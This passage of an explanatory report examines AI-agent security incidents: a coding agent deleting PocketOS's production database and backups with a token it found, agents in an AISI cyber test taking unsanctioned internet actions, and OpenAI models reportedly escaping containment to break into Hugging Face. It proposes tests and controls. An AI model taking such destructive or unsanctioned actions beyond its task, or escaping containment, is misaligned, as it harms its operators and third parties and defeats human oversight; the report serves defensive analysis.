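- **Sender-constrained tokens.** The copied tokens would have been useless, unless Drift had stored the private keys beside them.
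- **Address restrictions.** Salesforce could have refused connections from outside Drift's own machines. The list would have had to be exact, because the thief also used a large cloud provider.
- **Limits on bulk export.** A cap on how many records the integration could fetch per hour would have given someone time to notice.

Short-lived access tokens would have helped less, because the thief also had refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire.

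### A domain token that could delete a database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, identified the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential did not match. To fix the problem, it set out to delete a storage volume, and it found a token in an unrelated file.

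The token was valid at Railway, which hosted the database, and PocketOS had wanted it for managing web domains. But according to The Daily WTF, Railway offered only a handful of permission levels, and even the narrowest allowed any action within one environment. The token could therefore be used to delete the database, which also deleted the backups stored on the same volume. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. Railway later restored the data from backups held elsewhere, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*.

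A token limited to domain settings would have prevented the deletion, even if the agent had still found and used it. A macaroon with the caveat "operation = change domain" could have imposed that limit, if Railway had supported macaroons. Keeping the token in a vault outside the agent's environment would also have prevented this particular accident. Binding the token to a private key would have helped only if the agent could not read or use that key.

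Crane complained that Railway should have required more confirmation before a destructive action, such as typing the name of the thing being deleted. An agent can type a name as easily as it can make the original call, so a confirmation is useful here only if it reaches a person through a channel the agent does not control.

### More access than the task needed

In a related incident in July 2026, agents in a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test of cyber skills took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms these figures, which had appeared in the trade press. Some of the actions targeted real people and organisations, but AISI found no resulting harm.

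AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but that access also let them do much more. No agent broke out of its sandbox. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes the access as a capability broader than the agents' intended authority. A list of permitted download sites would have narrowed that access, though any site that also accepts uploads would need further limits. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to these.

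According to Forlini (2026), the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems that month did escape their containment, and OpenAI discovered the break-in only about a week later (*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of the failures above depended on planted text, which is what AgentDojo, InjecAgent and similar benchmarks test. A test for each would look quite different:

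| Failure | Who caused it | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Open tool server | Any outsider | Call each tool without a credential |
| Drift | A credential thief | Copy a token to another machine and try to use it |
| PocketOS | The agent, with no attacker | Leave an overly powerful test token where the agent can find it |
| AISI's evaluation | The agent, with no attacker | Set a very hard task and record every outside connection |

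The first two tests do not need a language model, and ordinary security testers could run them in an afternoon. The other two need one because the outcome depends on what the agent tries when its task becomes difficult.

The permission systems tested on benchmarks might still have helped PocketOS, but only if they covered every way the agent could reach Railway. A checker that checks only calls to a fixed list of tools would miss the deletion if the agent could also run any command and use any token it found on disk.

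Public cases don't show that prompt injection is rare, because they favour failures that somebody could recognise afterwards. When an injected instruction succeeds, the service's log shows an authorised agent making a permitted request, and the owner may never discover that a document prompted it. A stolen token used from an unfamiliar address leaves a clearer trace, and a missing database is obvious.

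### Why nobody knows the failure rate

How much publicity an incident gets depends on who was harmed as well as what went wrong. The Drift theft affected hundreds of companies through one supplier, so Google, Salesforce and Salesloft all had to notify people. The PocketOS deletion became widely known because the company's founder wrote about it. A company that quietly restored its database, or whose service blocked the deletion, would have had little reason to publish anything.

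Incident databases inherit this bias because they often rely on the press. The OECD marks its summary of the PocketOS case as AI-generated. The report in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25, 2026", but that day was a Saturday. Entries in several databases can look like independent confirmation even when most of their details come from one person's post. Crane's account may be accurate, but he was a customer harmed by the incident and had complaints about both suppliers. The agent's written "confession" adds little evidence, since a model's later explanation of an action is not a record of what caused it.

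Surveys of companies could reveal some failures that never become public. But respondents can report only what they have noticed, and even Cloudflare, a security company, learned from its suppliers that its data had been stolen. A broad question such as "Has an agent ever done something unintended?" would also count both a badly formatted email and a deleted database. Security vendors that sponsor such surveys have an incentive to ask broad questions like this.

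The larger gap is the lack of data on runs in which nothing went wrong. Ten known failures would be much more worrying in 1,000 runs than in a billion, but companies rarely publish the number of runs or how closely they checked them. AISI is an exception, and its figures imply that unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and in one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' safety filters for cyber misuse and some of the tasks were misconfigured. The runs were also not independent, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left behind.

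A company could estimate its own rate of serious failures by logging every run and checking a random sample. If one run in 10,000 had a serious failure, the company would have to check about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It would also have to recognise harmful requests that the policy allowed.
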